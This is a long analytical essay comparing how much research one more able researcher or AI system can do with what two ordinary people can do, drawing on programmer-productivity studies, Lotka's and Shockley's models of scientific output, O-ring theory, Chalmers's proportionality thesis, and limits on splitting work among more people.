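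Returns can also diminish without any fixed ceiling. A post on Princeton University's CITP Blog supposes that a system's intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

dI/dt ∝ log I

On a scale where this holds, a system would have to go from 100 units to 10,000 to double its rate of improvement. Intelligence would grow roughly in proportion to T × log T over a time T, which is barely faster than linear growth. The author admits that nobody can be sure whether designing machines works this way but, having studied complexity theory, finds diminishing returns like those in chess very plausible. The author argues that even the possibility casts real doubt on Good's claim that an explosion would unquestionably follow. That seems a fair criticism of Good, but it concerns how quickly successive systems improve, not how much research one of them does.

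A ceiling rules out a system twice as able as a person only if that person is already more than halfway to it. If a researcher turns experience into skill at 30% of the best possible rate, a system could be twice as efficient by reaching 60%, but nothing can be twice as efficient as a researcher at 70%. Chollet's remark that people are near the ceiling is about smart people, whereas the claim that a system could be twice as intelligent as a human is about an ordinary person. If the smartest people are near the ceiling and most researchers are well below it, some people may already have twice the ordinary researcher's ability, which would show that such ability is possible.

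A small advantage in skill can also matter a great deal. Gwern calculates that the top chess program of 2016 would be expected to score about 94% in single games against Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, but would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. A small advantage can also decide some races in research, such as the race to publish a proof first. It matters less to a field's total progress, since the second team's proof would have served nearly as well.

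Smith grants that Chollet may be right about the ceiling but still expects large gains, because machines have advantages that don't depend on it. One is the ability to gather knowledge that nobody can write down. The German company Zeiss makes extremely precise mirrors using many small techniques. Each employee knows different ones and doesn't always notice using them. Smith thinks AI could collect this kind of knowledge from sensors and recordings, then test improvements quickly.

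Smith also suggests that some regularities in nature, which he calls "cloud laws", may be too complex for a person to grasp or explain. Language seems to follow such laws, since AI models learned to produce it after researchers had failed for decades to reduce it to simple rules. If a pattern is too diffuse for one person to understand or describe to another, adding a second person won't help, and adding a thousand might not either. This would contradict Chollet's view that groups of people with good tools can keep up with AI. But the argument is speculative, because language is the only clear example he gives, and nobody knows how many unsolved research problems are like it.

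### Humanity's limit and the pair's limit

The limit on what all of humanity can do is very different from the limit on what two people can do, and evidence about one tells us little about the other. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers of ordinary ability and the duplication exponent λ is 0.75. Under the growth equation, the field makes 1,000 times as much progress as one person, and two people make 1.68 times as much. A system that makes 50 times one person's progress would reach only 5% of the field's rate, but about 30 times the pair's. The exponent may well be different for a pair than for a whole field, but the two limits are so far apart that this hardly matters.

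A newcomer's effect on the whole field is just as uninformative. Adding two ordinary researchers would raise the field's progress by about 0.015%, and adding a system worth fifty researchers would raise it by about 0.37%. Both increases look negligible, although the second is about 25 times the first. So even if Naam and Vinding are right that any newcomer is a small part of a large enterprise, it doesn't follow that a system with twice a person's ability is worth two people.

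Examples of exceptional individuals have the opposite weakness. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. If one person beats ten, matching that person might take eleven people of the same kind, or ten thousand, or no number might be enough. A single contest can't show which, because the answer depends on how a group's results change as it grows.

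In the growth equation, enough people can always match a more productive researcher. Matching one who makes 50 times one person's progress takes 50 people if λ is 1, about 184 if it is 0.75, and 2,500 if it is 0.5. The number is finite for any λ above zero because the equation puts no ceiling on what a larger group can achieve. If there are problems that no number of ordinary researchers could solve, the equation is wrong for those problems, however low λ is.

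## How much one engineer outproduces another

The idea of the "10x engineer" owes much of its fame to an experiment designed to compare ways of working rather than individual engineers. In the 1960s, computer managers had to choose whether programmers would work online, typing at a terminal that shared a computer with other users, or offline, handing in a program and waiting for the results. Sackman, Erikson and Grant, in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), timed people working both ways at the System Development Corporation in California.

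### The experiment behind 28 to 1

Twelve programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, each wrote and debugged two programs. "Algebra" computed the value of equations that a user typed in, and "Maze" found the only path through a maze of 20 by 20 cells. Each programmer debugged one program online and the other offline, where the results of each run took two hours to come back. Debugging time included waiting for results, and ran from when the program compiled without serious errors until it handled a standard set of test inputs correctly.

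People debugged faster online than offline, but the differences between individuals were much larger. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the Algebra program and the fastest took 6, which gives the famous ratio of 28 to 1. This was the largest of the ten ratios that Sackman and his co-authors listed. The other nine ranged from 5 to 1 for the length of the Maze program to 26 to 1 for the time spent debugging it.

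They concluded that a poor programmer could use up as much time or money as 5, 10 or 20 good ones, and that employers should find such people and weed them out. One very slow person accounted for much of the spread. Average debugging times for Algebra were 34.5 hours online and roughly 50 offline, which means that the eleven people other than the slowest averaged about 31 hours. The fastest programmer was therefore 28 times as fast as the slowest but only about five times as fast as that average.

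Criticism came early. Lampson, in *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance*", objected in 1967 that the experimenters had failed to consider what their numbers meant. The ratio spread anyway. Dickey, in *Programmer Variability* (1981), traced it from a panellist at a NATO conference in October 1968 to the trade press and then to textbooks. (One of the books he lists is Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, better known for the rule that adding people to a late project makes it later.)

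Dickey also went back to the original data and found that the person who took 170 hours had worked offline in machine language, the computer's own instruction codes, while the person who took 6 hours had worked online in a high-level language, which is much easier to write. After allowing for such differences, Dickey could attribute a ratio of only 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves. Even that ratio depended on one programmer with three years' experience, who was five times slower than six of the other seven in the comparison.

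Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, made a milder correction. The ratio fell to 14 to 1 when he compared only people who had worked under the same condition, and to 9.5 to 1 when he also excluded those who had used machine language. He conceded that choosing a language could count as part of a programmer's skill. Comparing only people with the same tools is fairer to the slower programmers, but it leaves out some of the skill that makes others faster. This matters for research because choosing the method is a large part of the work.

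### Larger samples

Thirty years later people were still citing the study of twelve programmers, so Prechelt collected results from other experiments, covering 614 people and 61 tasks. To keep one very slow person from deciding the result, he split each group into a slower and a faster half and compared their median times. The typical ratio was about 2 to 1. Between the slowest and fastest quarters it was usually 2 or 3 to 1. Times varied more for writing programs from scratch than for changing or understanding existing ones. On tasks other than writing programs from scratch, the slowest person rarely took more than 10 times as long as the fastest.

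The consultants Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister ran the Coding Wars, programming competitions in which people worked at their own offices. In their 1984 study, as Prechelt reports it, 166 professionals from 35 organisations solved the same task, and the slower half took 1.9 times as long as the faster half. That ratio includes differences between offices as well as between people, and it may include differences between programming languages. The blog post *No Silver Programmers* (2008) points out that the original graph marked the entries written in COBOL, an old business language, and that the version in DeMarco and Lister's book *Peopleware* left the marking out.

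A ratio from one task can't show whether the same people would be fast on the next one. William Nichols, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, could check this because the institute had spent twenty years teaching a course in which everyone wrote the same ten programs. His analysis, published in 2019, covered the 494 people who had used C, and he describes it in an interview on Changelog's *The 10x developer myth*. Most of the programs took between two and six hours.

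Nichols ranked the programmers by their time on each program and found that their ranks varied widely. Someone who typically came 250th was almost as likely to come 125th or 375th on any one program. Even the fastest few sometimes dropped to about 100th. Almost half of the variation in times was between different programs by the same person. Most of the remaining variation was among the slow programmers, and *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) attributes most of the differences to a few very low performances. Some of those are probably not representative of working programmers, because the course also included managers who hadn't programmed for a while.

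The main study since then, Jørgensen's *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* (2023), combined Nichols's 494 programmers with three other groups, for a total of 630 people and 21 tasks. It measured productivity as tasks per hour rather than hours per task. On average, the top half of programmers were 2.44 times as productive as the bottom half, and a programmer at the 90th percentile was about four times as productive as one at the 10th. Jørgensen attributes 37% of the variation in Nichols's data to differences within the same person, a smaller share than Nichols did, possibly because he worked with logarithms, which give extremely slow results less weight.

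Some experts still defend the tenfold figure. McConnell's *What Does 10x Mean?* calls a tenfold difference between programmers of equal experience one of the most replicated results in software engineering. If he means the gap between the best and the worst, the larger samples do include ratios of that size. But "10x engineer" usually means ten times the average. Guzdial's *Is There a 10x Gap Between Best and Average Programmers?* quotes the software writer Joel Spolsky, who puts the gap between the best and the average at five or ten times and concludes that companies must hire the very best. McConnell adds that tenfold differences also appear between whole teams in the same industry. A person's speed may therefore partly reflect their team.

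### From the worst programmer to the typical one

A ratio of best to worst can be converted into a ratio of best to typical, given an assumption about how output varies. Suppose three people take 2, 8 and 32 hours over the same program. The slowest takes 16 times as long as the fastest, but the middle person takes only 4 times as long. The times are evenly spaced in multiples, since each is four times the one before, and this is what "symmetric on a log scale" means. The median is then as many times slower than the best as it is faster than the worst:

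best / median = median / worst

Multiplying the two equal ratios gives best/worst, so each of them is its square root:

best / median = √(best / worst)

| Best to worst | Source of the ratio | Best to median |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Sackman and colleagues, as published | 5.3 |
| 14 | Prechelt, same working condition | 3.7 |
| 10 | the popular figure | 3.2 |
| 9.5 | Prechelt, also without machine language | 3.1 |
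| 5 | Dickey | 2.2 |

The assumption is reasonable for programmers. Jørgensen fitted six distributions to his data on 21 tasks. The lognormal, a bell curve on a log scale, fitted best for ten tasks, and a similar distribution with a thinner upper tail fitted best for another ten. He also asked 74 experienced developers to imagine seven colleagues doing the same task separately, and to estimate from experience how long the fastest and slowest would take. On average, their answers made the most productive colleague 4.27 times as productive as the least productive one and 2.12 times as productive as the average one, which is close to the square root of 4.27 (2.07).

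Another check comes from an experiment in which people wrote the same program in Java. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) reports times from 3.8 to 63 hours, a ratio of 17, or about 4 after taking the square root. A quarter of the people finished within 7.25 hours and three quarters within 18.5, so the fastest person was between 1.9 and 4.9 times as fast as the median. The paper compares the 90th percentile with the median, gets 3.7, and concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones. But those seem to be percentiles of hours, in which case the ratio shows that a slow programmer takes 3.7 times as long as the median one.

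The example of the three people who took 2, 8 and 32 hours also helps explain why some writers worry about bad programmers and others focus on finding good ones. The slowest person takes 24 hours more than the middle one, and the fastest takes only 6 hours less. In a 32-hour week, however, they write 1, 4 and 16 programs, so the slowest writes 3 fewer than the middle one and the fastest writes 12 more. Jørgensen concludes that an employer hiring for one fixed job should mainly avoid the worst people, while an employer who pays for a year of someone's time gains more by finding the best. A research laboratory is usually the second kind of employer.

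The ratio between the best and worst performers also tends to be larger in larger groups. If productivity is lognormal and varies as much as Jørgensen estimates for Nichols's programmers, a typical group of 12 would have a best-to-worst ratio of about 7 on a single task, and a typical group of 500 from the same population would have a ratio of about 36. In a small group, one unusual person can also change the ratio greatly.

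Taking the square root still counts one good day as skill. Jørgensen's estimates can be used to correct for this because they separate lasting differences between people from variation within the same person. Under the same lognormal assumption, about one programmer in 14 is reliably more than twice as productive as the median, and about one in 640 is more than four times as productive. About one in two million would be more than ten times as productive, but that estimate is weak because it extrapolates far beyond a sample of 494. On any single task, where luck also matters, the same assumptions imply that about one result in 20,000 would be at least ten times as fast as the median. Such results should therefore be about a hundred times as common as programmers who are reliably that productive.

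### What a timed exercise leaves out

All these numbers come from short tasks with a clear end, and a fast programmer on such a task may have cut corners. Nichols told his interviewers that he had only partial control over quality. The course recorded the defects that testing revealed, but the instructors told people not to worry about every unusual case. Prechelt warns that participants in most of his experiments saved time by doing lower-quality work, whether or not they meant to. Jørgensen excluded poor solutions or sent them back for repair.

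Excluding failures also loses information about difficult tasks, because a person who never finishes has no time to put into a ratio. On the hardest of Jørgensen's tasks, only 15 of 100 professionals produced an acceptable program. Those 15 worked at nearly the same speed, and the ratio between their 90th and 10th percentiles was 1.26, the smallest in the study. Anyone who looked only at the times would conclude that ability hardly mattered, even though 85 people had failed the task.

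Most of the exercises also removed decisions that an engineer would normally make. Nichols's students received the algorithms and only had to turn them into code. Sackman and his co-authors referred everyone to a published method for the Algebra program. In ordinary work, the choice of method can matter far more than the time it takes to write the code. Suppose two engineers each spend a week designing the database for a new product. They would get the same score on a test that measured only their time, but if one design adds an hour a day to the work of each person on a team of ten, the team loses 2,200 hours over 220 working days, which is more than one person works in a year.

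These effects build up in large projects. *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of a program with twice as many components as it needs, each using twice as much processing time as it should, so the program takes four times as long to run. The slowdown affects everyone who uses the program, which is how people arrive at ratios much larger than ten. Alan Eustace, then a Google executive, claimed that a top engineer is worth 300 times as much as an average one, referring to the value of the work rather than the amount of code. Such a figure could be right for a particular engineer, but it depends on how many people use the product, so the same design would be worth far less in a small company.

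Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. Jørgensen describes a study by Bryan (2012) of nearly 200 programmers who worked on one application at one company over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, and one person completed 8.3% of them. The average member of the top quarter therefore completed about ten times as many tasks as the average member of the other three quarters, and the top person completed about 17 times the overall average. These figures are the closest thing to a measurement of the "10x engineer". However, not all of the programmers worked on the application full time, so an unknown part of the gap comes from hours rather than ability.

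It is also uncertain whether differences between people grow as the work gets longer. Prechelt looked for such a trend across his experiments and found none. Jørgensen believes that complex work widens the gaps. His longest task was a small web project that took 41 hours on average, and the top half of the 16 developers were 2.8 times as productive as the bottom half, even though he had selected all of them for good past performance. In his earlier study, one developer finished a web project in less than a week while others needed weeks or months. Both studies had too few developers to settle the question, and a 41-hour project is tiny compared with a research programme. Data collected before AI coding tools became common also can't show whether those tools widen or narrow the gaps.

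### What the engineer example proves

In the argument about two people, the exceptional engineer is a counterexample to the claim that headcount limits output, so one worker can never do much more than one worker's share. The counterexample holds for programming, even after all the corrections. An engineer who reliably does the work of three median programmers outproduces two of them, even if the two divide the work perfectly and never get in each other's way. One such engineer is enough to refute the claim, and by the estimates above, about one programmer in 14 outproduces two median programmers.

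If two people produce exactly twice as much as one, an engineer must produce more than four times the median to make more than twice the pair's output. The published ratio of 28 to 1 corresponds to 5.3 times the median, which is enough, but the popular ratio of 10 to 1 corresponds to only 3.2 times.

The example is also meant to show that output rises faster than ability, so that a mind twice as able would do much more than twice the work. Showing this would require measuring the engineers' ability separately from their output, on a scale where "twice" has a meaning. None of these studies did. Sackman and his co-authors came closest, with a written test of programming knowledge. Its scores agreed with trainees' course grades but had no detectable relation to how well the experienced programmers performed. Years of experience are on such a scale, but they don't predict output either. Nichols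 found a very small negative relation, which he thinks may arise because companies promote their best programmers into management, and Jørgensen found weak negative correlations in the two groups he could check.

Without a proper scale for ability, the same results fit the conclusion that output rises faster than ability, in proportion to it, or more slowly. By Jørgensen's estimates, a programmer one standard deviation above the median is reliably about 1.6 times as productive as the median programmer. If ability is scored like IQ, with 15 points per standard deviation, the two programmers get 115 and 100, and output seems to rise much faster than ability. With 60 points per standard deviation, they get 160 and 100, and output is proportional to ability. With 100 points, they get 200 and 100, and output rises more slowly than ability.

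Measuring the parts of the work gives real ratios, because the number of steps in a plan and the time spent on each step both have a true zero. On those measures, the worker described earlier, who is twice as good at both planning and carrying out the plan, has four times the output. This is compatible with Jørgensen's finding that skill, motivation and other factors probably multiply one another rather than add up, as the physicist William Shockley proposed for scientists in 1957. Jørgensen cautions, however, that different mechanisms can produce the same distribution. The studies recorded total times, not steps, so an engineer with three times the median output might be three times as able as the median engineer, or only twice as able if output rises as ability to the power 1.6.

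## Why a modest difference in ability can become a large difference in research output

Shockley's idea that the effects of different skills multiply was an attempt to explain why some scientists publish so much more than others.

### How unequal scientific output is

In 1926, Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors listed in *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a textbook chapter, gives his result, now called Lotka's law:

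authors with n papers ≈ (authors with one paper) / n²

For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two and one had ten. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) reports that about 60% of contributors made a single contribution, and that Lotka examined physicists as well as chemists.

A later study of more than 15 million scientists found that fewer than 1% of them published at least one paper every year from 1996 to 2011. This group produced 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. The mathematician Paul Erdős wrote 1,475 papers with 511 co-authors. He averaged two a month for 60 years, about ten times the rate of a typical scientist today.

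Paper counts exaggerate differences in ability, however. Over five years, the average member of a history department published 1.2 papers and the average member of a chemistry department 10.5, so a count that mixes fields makes chemists look almost nine times as productive as historians. Every co-author usually gets credit for a whole paper, and some laboratory technicians have their names on hundreds. Researchers can also split one result into several papers. Eminent scientists tend to be prolific, but most prolific scientists never make a lasting contribution. A tenfold difference in papers may therefore reflect a much smaller difference in research progress, or a larger one if the more prolific scientist's papers are also better.

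The chapter contrasts science with sprinting, where the gold and bronze medallists in the 100 metres at the 2016 Olympics finished a tenth of a second apart. This is a little unfair, because it compares the best few runners with everyone who has ever published a paper. But no sprinter is ten times as fast as an ordinary adult, so the difference between the two activities still needs explaining.

### Shockley's eight factors

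Shockley collected publication records from large research laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven, and found that individual output was roughly lognormal, the distribution that also fits programmers' times. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, describes a typical laboratory of this kind, where more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small fraction wrote most of the papers.

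To explain this, Shockley suggested that a scientist has to do eight things to publish a paper:

1. think of a good problem
2. make progress on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write it up
5. write adequately
6. learn from criticism
7. submit the paper to a journal
8. make the changes the journal asks for

Failure at any of them means no paper. If p₁ is the scientist's chance of managing the first, p₂ the second, and so on, the rate of publication is proportional to all eight multiplied together:

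output ∝ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇ × p₈

Someone who is 50% better than a colleague on each of the eight factors produces about 26 times as many papers (1.5⁸). More generally, if k of the factors are proportional to ability, output is proportional to ability to the power k. The table shows a better scientist's output as a multiple of an ordinary scientist's.

| Better on each factor by | One factor | Three factors | All eight factors |
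|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.4 | 25.6 |
| 100% | 2 | 8 | 256 |

If two people produce exactly twice as much as one, a scientist who is 10% better on all eight factors outproduces the pair, and one who is 20% better produces more than twice as much as the pair.

These numbers depend on how often ordinary scientists fail. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so nobody can be 50% more likely to succeed at something that an ordinary scientist manages more than two-thirds of the time. If an ordinary scientist succeeds at each of the eight steps 90% of the time, they publish 43% of what they start, and even a scientist who never failed would publish only 2.3 times as much. So the model allows very large differences only in work that usually fails, which may well describe frontier research but doesn't describe routine research.

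Shockley's multiplication applies to chances of success, not to speed, because the times taken for each step add up. A scientist who takes half as long over each of the eight steps finishes a paper in half the time, and so writes twice as many papers, not 256 times as many. Shockley's argument therefore doesn't show that an AI that is merely faster than a person would gain more in output than it does in speed.

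It is also unclear how many of the eight factors would improve if intelligence doubled. Determination to submit a paper and patience with a journal's demands don't obviously depend on intelligence. A reader of *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an ecologist's blog post, points out that if the factors were unrelated, only about one scientist in 256 would be above average in all of them. The most productive scientists would then owe their output to a rare combination of separate strengths, and we could learn little from them about the effect of doubling one general ability. But if one ability improves all eight factors, its effect is enormous. Shockley's publication data can't distinguish between these cases.

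Other readers of the post note that collaborators can cover for each other's weaknesses. Suppose one scientist is half as likely as normal to write a result up adequately, and another is half as likely to think of a good problem. Alone, each publishes half the normal number of papers. If the first chooses the problems for both and the second does the writing, and this takes no extra time, both publish at the normal rate. Together they produce four times what either produced alone, so a single researcher needs more ability to match the pair than if their separate outputs were simply added.

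Shockley concluded that a laboratory that wanted papers for its money should hire the most productive researchers and pay them more. The most productive published at least ten times as much as their peers, while the best-paid earned at most 50% to 100% more. Salaries are a poor measure of what a researcher contributes because they also reflect fairness and rigid pay scales, so the modest pay differences are weak evidence that employers don't believe in tenfold differences in output.

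### One weak step in a team's work

Shockley's scientist has to succeed at everything alone. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, applies similar reasoning to teams, in which each worker does one task and a mistake in any task can ruin the product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one kind of component, its O-ring seals, failed. In the simplest version, a team's output is proportional to the quality of its workers multiplied together, where a worker's quality, q, is the share of the product's value that survives their work:

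output ∝ q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose a project succeeds only if all eight of its specialists do their parts successfully, and one of them succeeds 40% of the time. Replacing that person with someone who succeeds 80% of the time doubles the team's output. To double output by adding people, a laboratory would need a second team of eight. A better researcher adds the most where the existing team is weakest. If the specialist already succeeded 80% of the time, even a perfect replacement would increase output by only 25%.

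According to the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory*, the model assumes that several low-skill workers can't substitute for one high-skill worker, so it doesn't prove that they can't. A real laboratory might give the weak task to two people and use whichever attempt worked, if it could tell which one did.

Kremer also concludes that skilled workers end up working together. Raising the quality of one task by a fifth increases any team's output by a fifth, which is worth ten times as much to a team that produces ten times as much. The best teams can therefore pay the most for the best people. This sorting makes individual records harder to interpret, because a scientist at a leading laboratory also benefits from the skill of everyone else there.

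Some research depends much less than other research on its weakest part. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on why some countries are so much richer than others, contrasts two cases. When production needs all of its inputs, a problem at any point can greatly reduce output. When buyers can easily switch between goods, total output depends disproportionately on the most productive producers. Building a space telescope is like the first case, because one faulty part can make the telescope useless. Searching for a mathematical proof is closer to the second, because one correct proof is enough and failed attempts do little harm. A weak colleague therefore does far more damage to the telescope project, though the best person matters greatly in both.

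### Better plans and faster steps

The gains from better planning and faster work also multiply each other, even if nothing fails. *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes a worker who gets four times as much done this way.

The essay illustrates the value of a good plan with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour. A fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet, and the question is how far it flies. One method is to work out the length of each leg of the fly's journey and add up the infinite series. A much shorter one is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Someone who picks the long method and doesn't know the formula for the series may never finish. (Von Neumann supposedly gave the answer at once and, when asked about the trick, said that he had summed the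 series. If the story is true, enough speed can make up for a poor plan.)

In a large project, people divide the work into parts, the parts into smaller parts, and so on. If a poor planner uses twice as many parts as necessary at each of three levels, the project has eight times as many basic steps. If each step also takes twice as long, the project takes sixteen times as long. The essay argues that this compounding matters most for complex, difficult and novel work, which includes much of AI research.

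Nobody has measured how often real projects compound in this way. The essay leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI development. The lower figure would be right if progress mostly requires a long series of routine steps, each supplying information for the next, and the higher one if people keep missing breakthroughs they could have found in data they already had.

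### How much of the difference is ability

A modest advantage could produce a large difference in output in any of these ways, but the differences Lotka and Shockley found may not have come from ability. To find out, researchers need to measure ability before scientists begin their careers.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth gave the SAT, an American university entrance test, to children of about 13, several years before most people take it. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, followed 1,975 participants from the top 1% of ability into their early thirties. Even within this group, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to earn doctorates and patents. This is evidence against the idea that ability stops mattering once someone is clever enough. Scientific success can't have raised the scores,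 because the scores came first, but high scores may also have helped by bringing the children better schools and more encouragement. The study also can't show how much more a person of twice the ability achieves, because a test score has no true zero.

The main rival explanation is cumulative advantage. The sociologist Robert Merton called it the "Matthew effect", after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. A scientist with an early success gets grants, students and invitations, which make the next success more likely. Price's 1976 paper *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* showed that such a process can produce very unequal results among people who start out identical.

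His simplest example uses a large number of urns, each holding one red ball and one black. A player draws a ball at random from an urn. If it is red, it counts as a success, and the player puts it back with another red ball, which raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 2/3 and then to 3/4. The player moves to the next urn at the first black ball. With N urns, the results are:

urns with at least n successes = N / (n + 1)

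urns with exactly n successes = N / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

Out of 1,000 urns, about 500 have no successes, 100 have nine or more, and ten have 99 or more. For large n, the number of urns with exactly n successes falls roughly as 1/n², as in Lotka's law. In a version that starts each author with one paper, half the authors never publish again and a sixth publish exactly two papers in total. Lotka's law gives about 60% and 15%, so the model comes fairly close even though it assumes all authors are equally talented.

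So the shape of the distribution is not evidence of large differences in ability, nor is it evidence against them, since Shockley's multiplication produces a similar shape. *Productivity of a Scientist* notes that telling the two distributions apart often takes much more data than Lotka had. But the explanations imply different output for a better researcher. If cumulative advantage explains most of the gap, someone with twice the ability but an ordinary scientist's grants and assistants would produce much less than the most successful scientists do.

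Careers offer a way to separate the two. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied the publication records of 2,887 physicists and found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. If success made each later paper better, the biggest successes should tend to come late. They therefore modelled the citations a paper receives as the product of two numbers:

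impact of a paper = Q × p

Here p is luck, which varies from paper to paper and has the same distribution for everyone. Q is specific to each scientist and stays about the same throughout a career. With the same luck, a scientist with twice the Q of a colleague gets twice the citations from each paper. The model fits people's later citation records well, which suggests that scientists differ in lasting ways. But a well-known name or a good laboratory could also raise the citations of every paper, so Q isn't a pure measure of ability. The finding about timing concerns the impact of each paper rather than how many papers a person writes.

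Leading scientists can also raise their collaborators' output. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examined 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. After the deaths, the quality-adjusted output of the scientists' collaborators fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. For a scientist with 50 collaborators, a loss of 6% each adds up to the normal output of three people, which a count of the scientist's own papers would not include.

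However, collaborators are only part of a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied fields in which a leading scientist had died. Collaborators published less in the field afterwards, but the number of papers by outsiders rose by about 8%, and these were unusually likely to become highly cited. Some outsiders had apparently stayed away while the scientist was alive. The scientist's own output and the drop in collaborators' output therefore both overstate how much the scientist added to the field.

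### Chalmers's thesis and the difference between intelligence and design

Chalmers's proportionality thesis, in *The Singularity*, is that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true, a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designers can design another that is at least 10% more intelligent than itself.

Read literally, the thesis gives little support to the view that a better researcher is worth far more than two ordinary ones. If progress is proportional to ability, a system with twice a person's ability can never make more than twice the progress of two people. It can do so if progress rises as ability to the power k, as in Shockley's model, and k is greater than 1 + λ, where λ is the duplication exponent. The system makes more progress than the pair whenever k is greater than λ.

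Chalmers suspects the true relationship is steeper. He argues that a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs and a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation. He cites the contrast between Turing and an average person as evidence.

Thorstad objects that this contrast confuses intelligence with design capacity. Chalmers had listed a weak link between the two as one way his thesis might fail, and had suggested that the argument would work equally well if it were about design capacity throughout. Thorstad replies that Turing's computers may not have been able to design anything, in which case the example doesn't show design capacity passing from one generation to the next.

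The results from the precocious children suggest that test scores and inventiveness are related, since children with higher scores later earned more patents, but loosely enough that many intelligent people invent nothing. The objection therefore shows that the thesis is wrong to say "always", but not that intelligence is irrelevant to design. When comparing a system with two people, it makes sense to ask how good the system is at research and to treat its scores on other tasks as weak evidence of that.

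Thorstad also objects that Turing is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Later gains may take more research. In the 1950s, for instance, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount yielded less than one. Chalmers considers a similar possibility, in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a gain of 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains would total only about 21%.

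The shortage of easy discoveries is a strong objection to the idea that improvements can continue endlessly, but a much weaker objection to the claim that one better researcher can outproduce two ordinary ones. Two people who start work today face the same shortage as the system does. The better researcher's advantage might even grow on harder problems, if ordinary researchers fail at them more often.

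A comment under *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, agrees that "intelligence" is too vague to support a tight argument and proposes an argument that doesn't use the term. If investment in AI makes the equivalent of a year of a researcher's work cheaper fast enough, total research effort could grow faster than the problems get harder, whether or not intelligence increases. This argument avoids the dispute about Turing, but it still requires a way to decide how many ordinary researchers equal one better researcher.

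## What additional people add, and what they cannot replace

How many ordinary researchers it takes to match one better researcher depends partly on how much each additional person adds. A company that builds a second factory identical to its first doubles its output. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that duplicating a research team does not necessarily double its progress. Everyone can use an idea once somebody has found it, so a second team that only repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing.

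### Repeated work and time spent coordinating

Researchers repeat each other's work. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Their list doesn't show what share of research is duplication, since it leaves out everyone who dropped a project after learning that someone else had finished it. Duplication can also be useful, because a second team that gets the same result helps confirm it.

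The loss grows with the size of the group. Suppose a field has 20 equally promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random without telling anybody. Two people pick the same idea one time in 20, so on average they test 1.95 different ideas and waste 2.5% of their work. Ten people test about 8 different ideas and waste 20% of their work, and a hundred test just under 20 and waste 80%.

*AgentRxiv* (2025) describes three laboratories run by AI systems instead of people, which worked at the same time and wrote 40 papers each. Together they cost about $280, compared with $92 for a single laboratory that wrote 40 papers. The three reached higher accuracy sooner, but they used their computing less efficiently and sometimes ran similar experiments before they could learn from each other's results. Most of the extra cost comes from running three laboratories instead of one, so the cost difference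 doesn't show how much work they duplicated.

Talking prevents duplication but takes time. This is one of the reasons behind Brooks's law, the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) summarises the law as a claim that the cost of communication grows with the square of the team's size. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, which is one pair for two people, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. If each person spends 5% of their time keeping up with each colleague, the team's output, in units of one person working alone, is:

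output = n × (1 − 0.05 × (n − 1))

Two people produce 1.9 units and ten produce 5.5. Twenty produce 1 unit, the same as one person, and with 21 people nobody has time left to work. Real organisations avoid this by splitting into small teams and having only a few people communicate between teams, so the formula exaggerates the loss in a large group.

New people also need training. Suppose a team of three has two months of work left, or six person-months, and the manager adds three people. Training each newcomer takes all of one experienced colleague's time for the first month, so the project makes no progress. The six people then finish the work in the second month, which is when the original three would have finished without help. If the larger team also spends extra time on coordination, it finishes later.

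Some work can't be shared out at all. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, which says that serial steps put a hard upper bound on how much parallel work can speed something up. If s is the share of a project that is serial, then n people speed it up by:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

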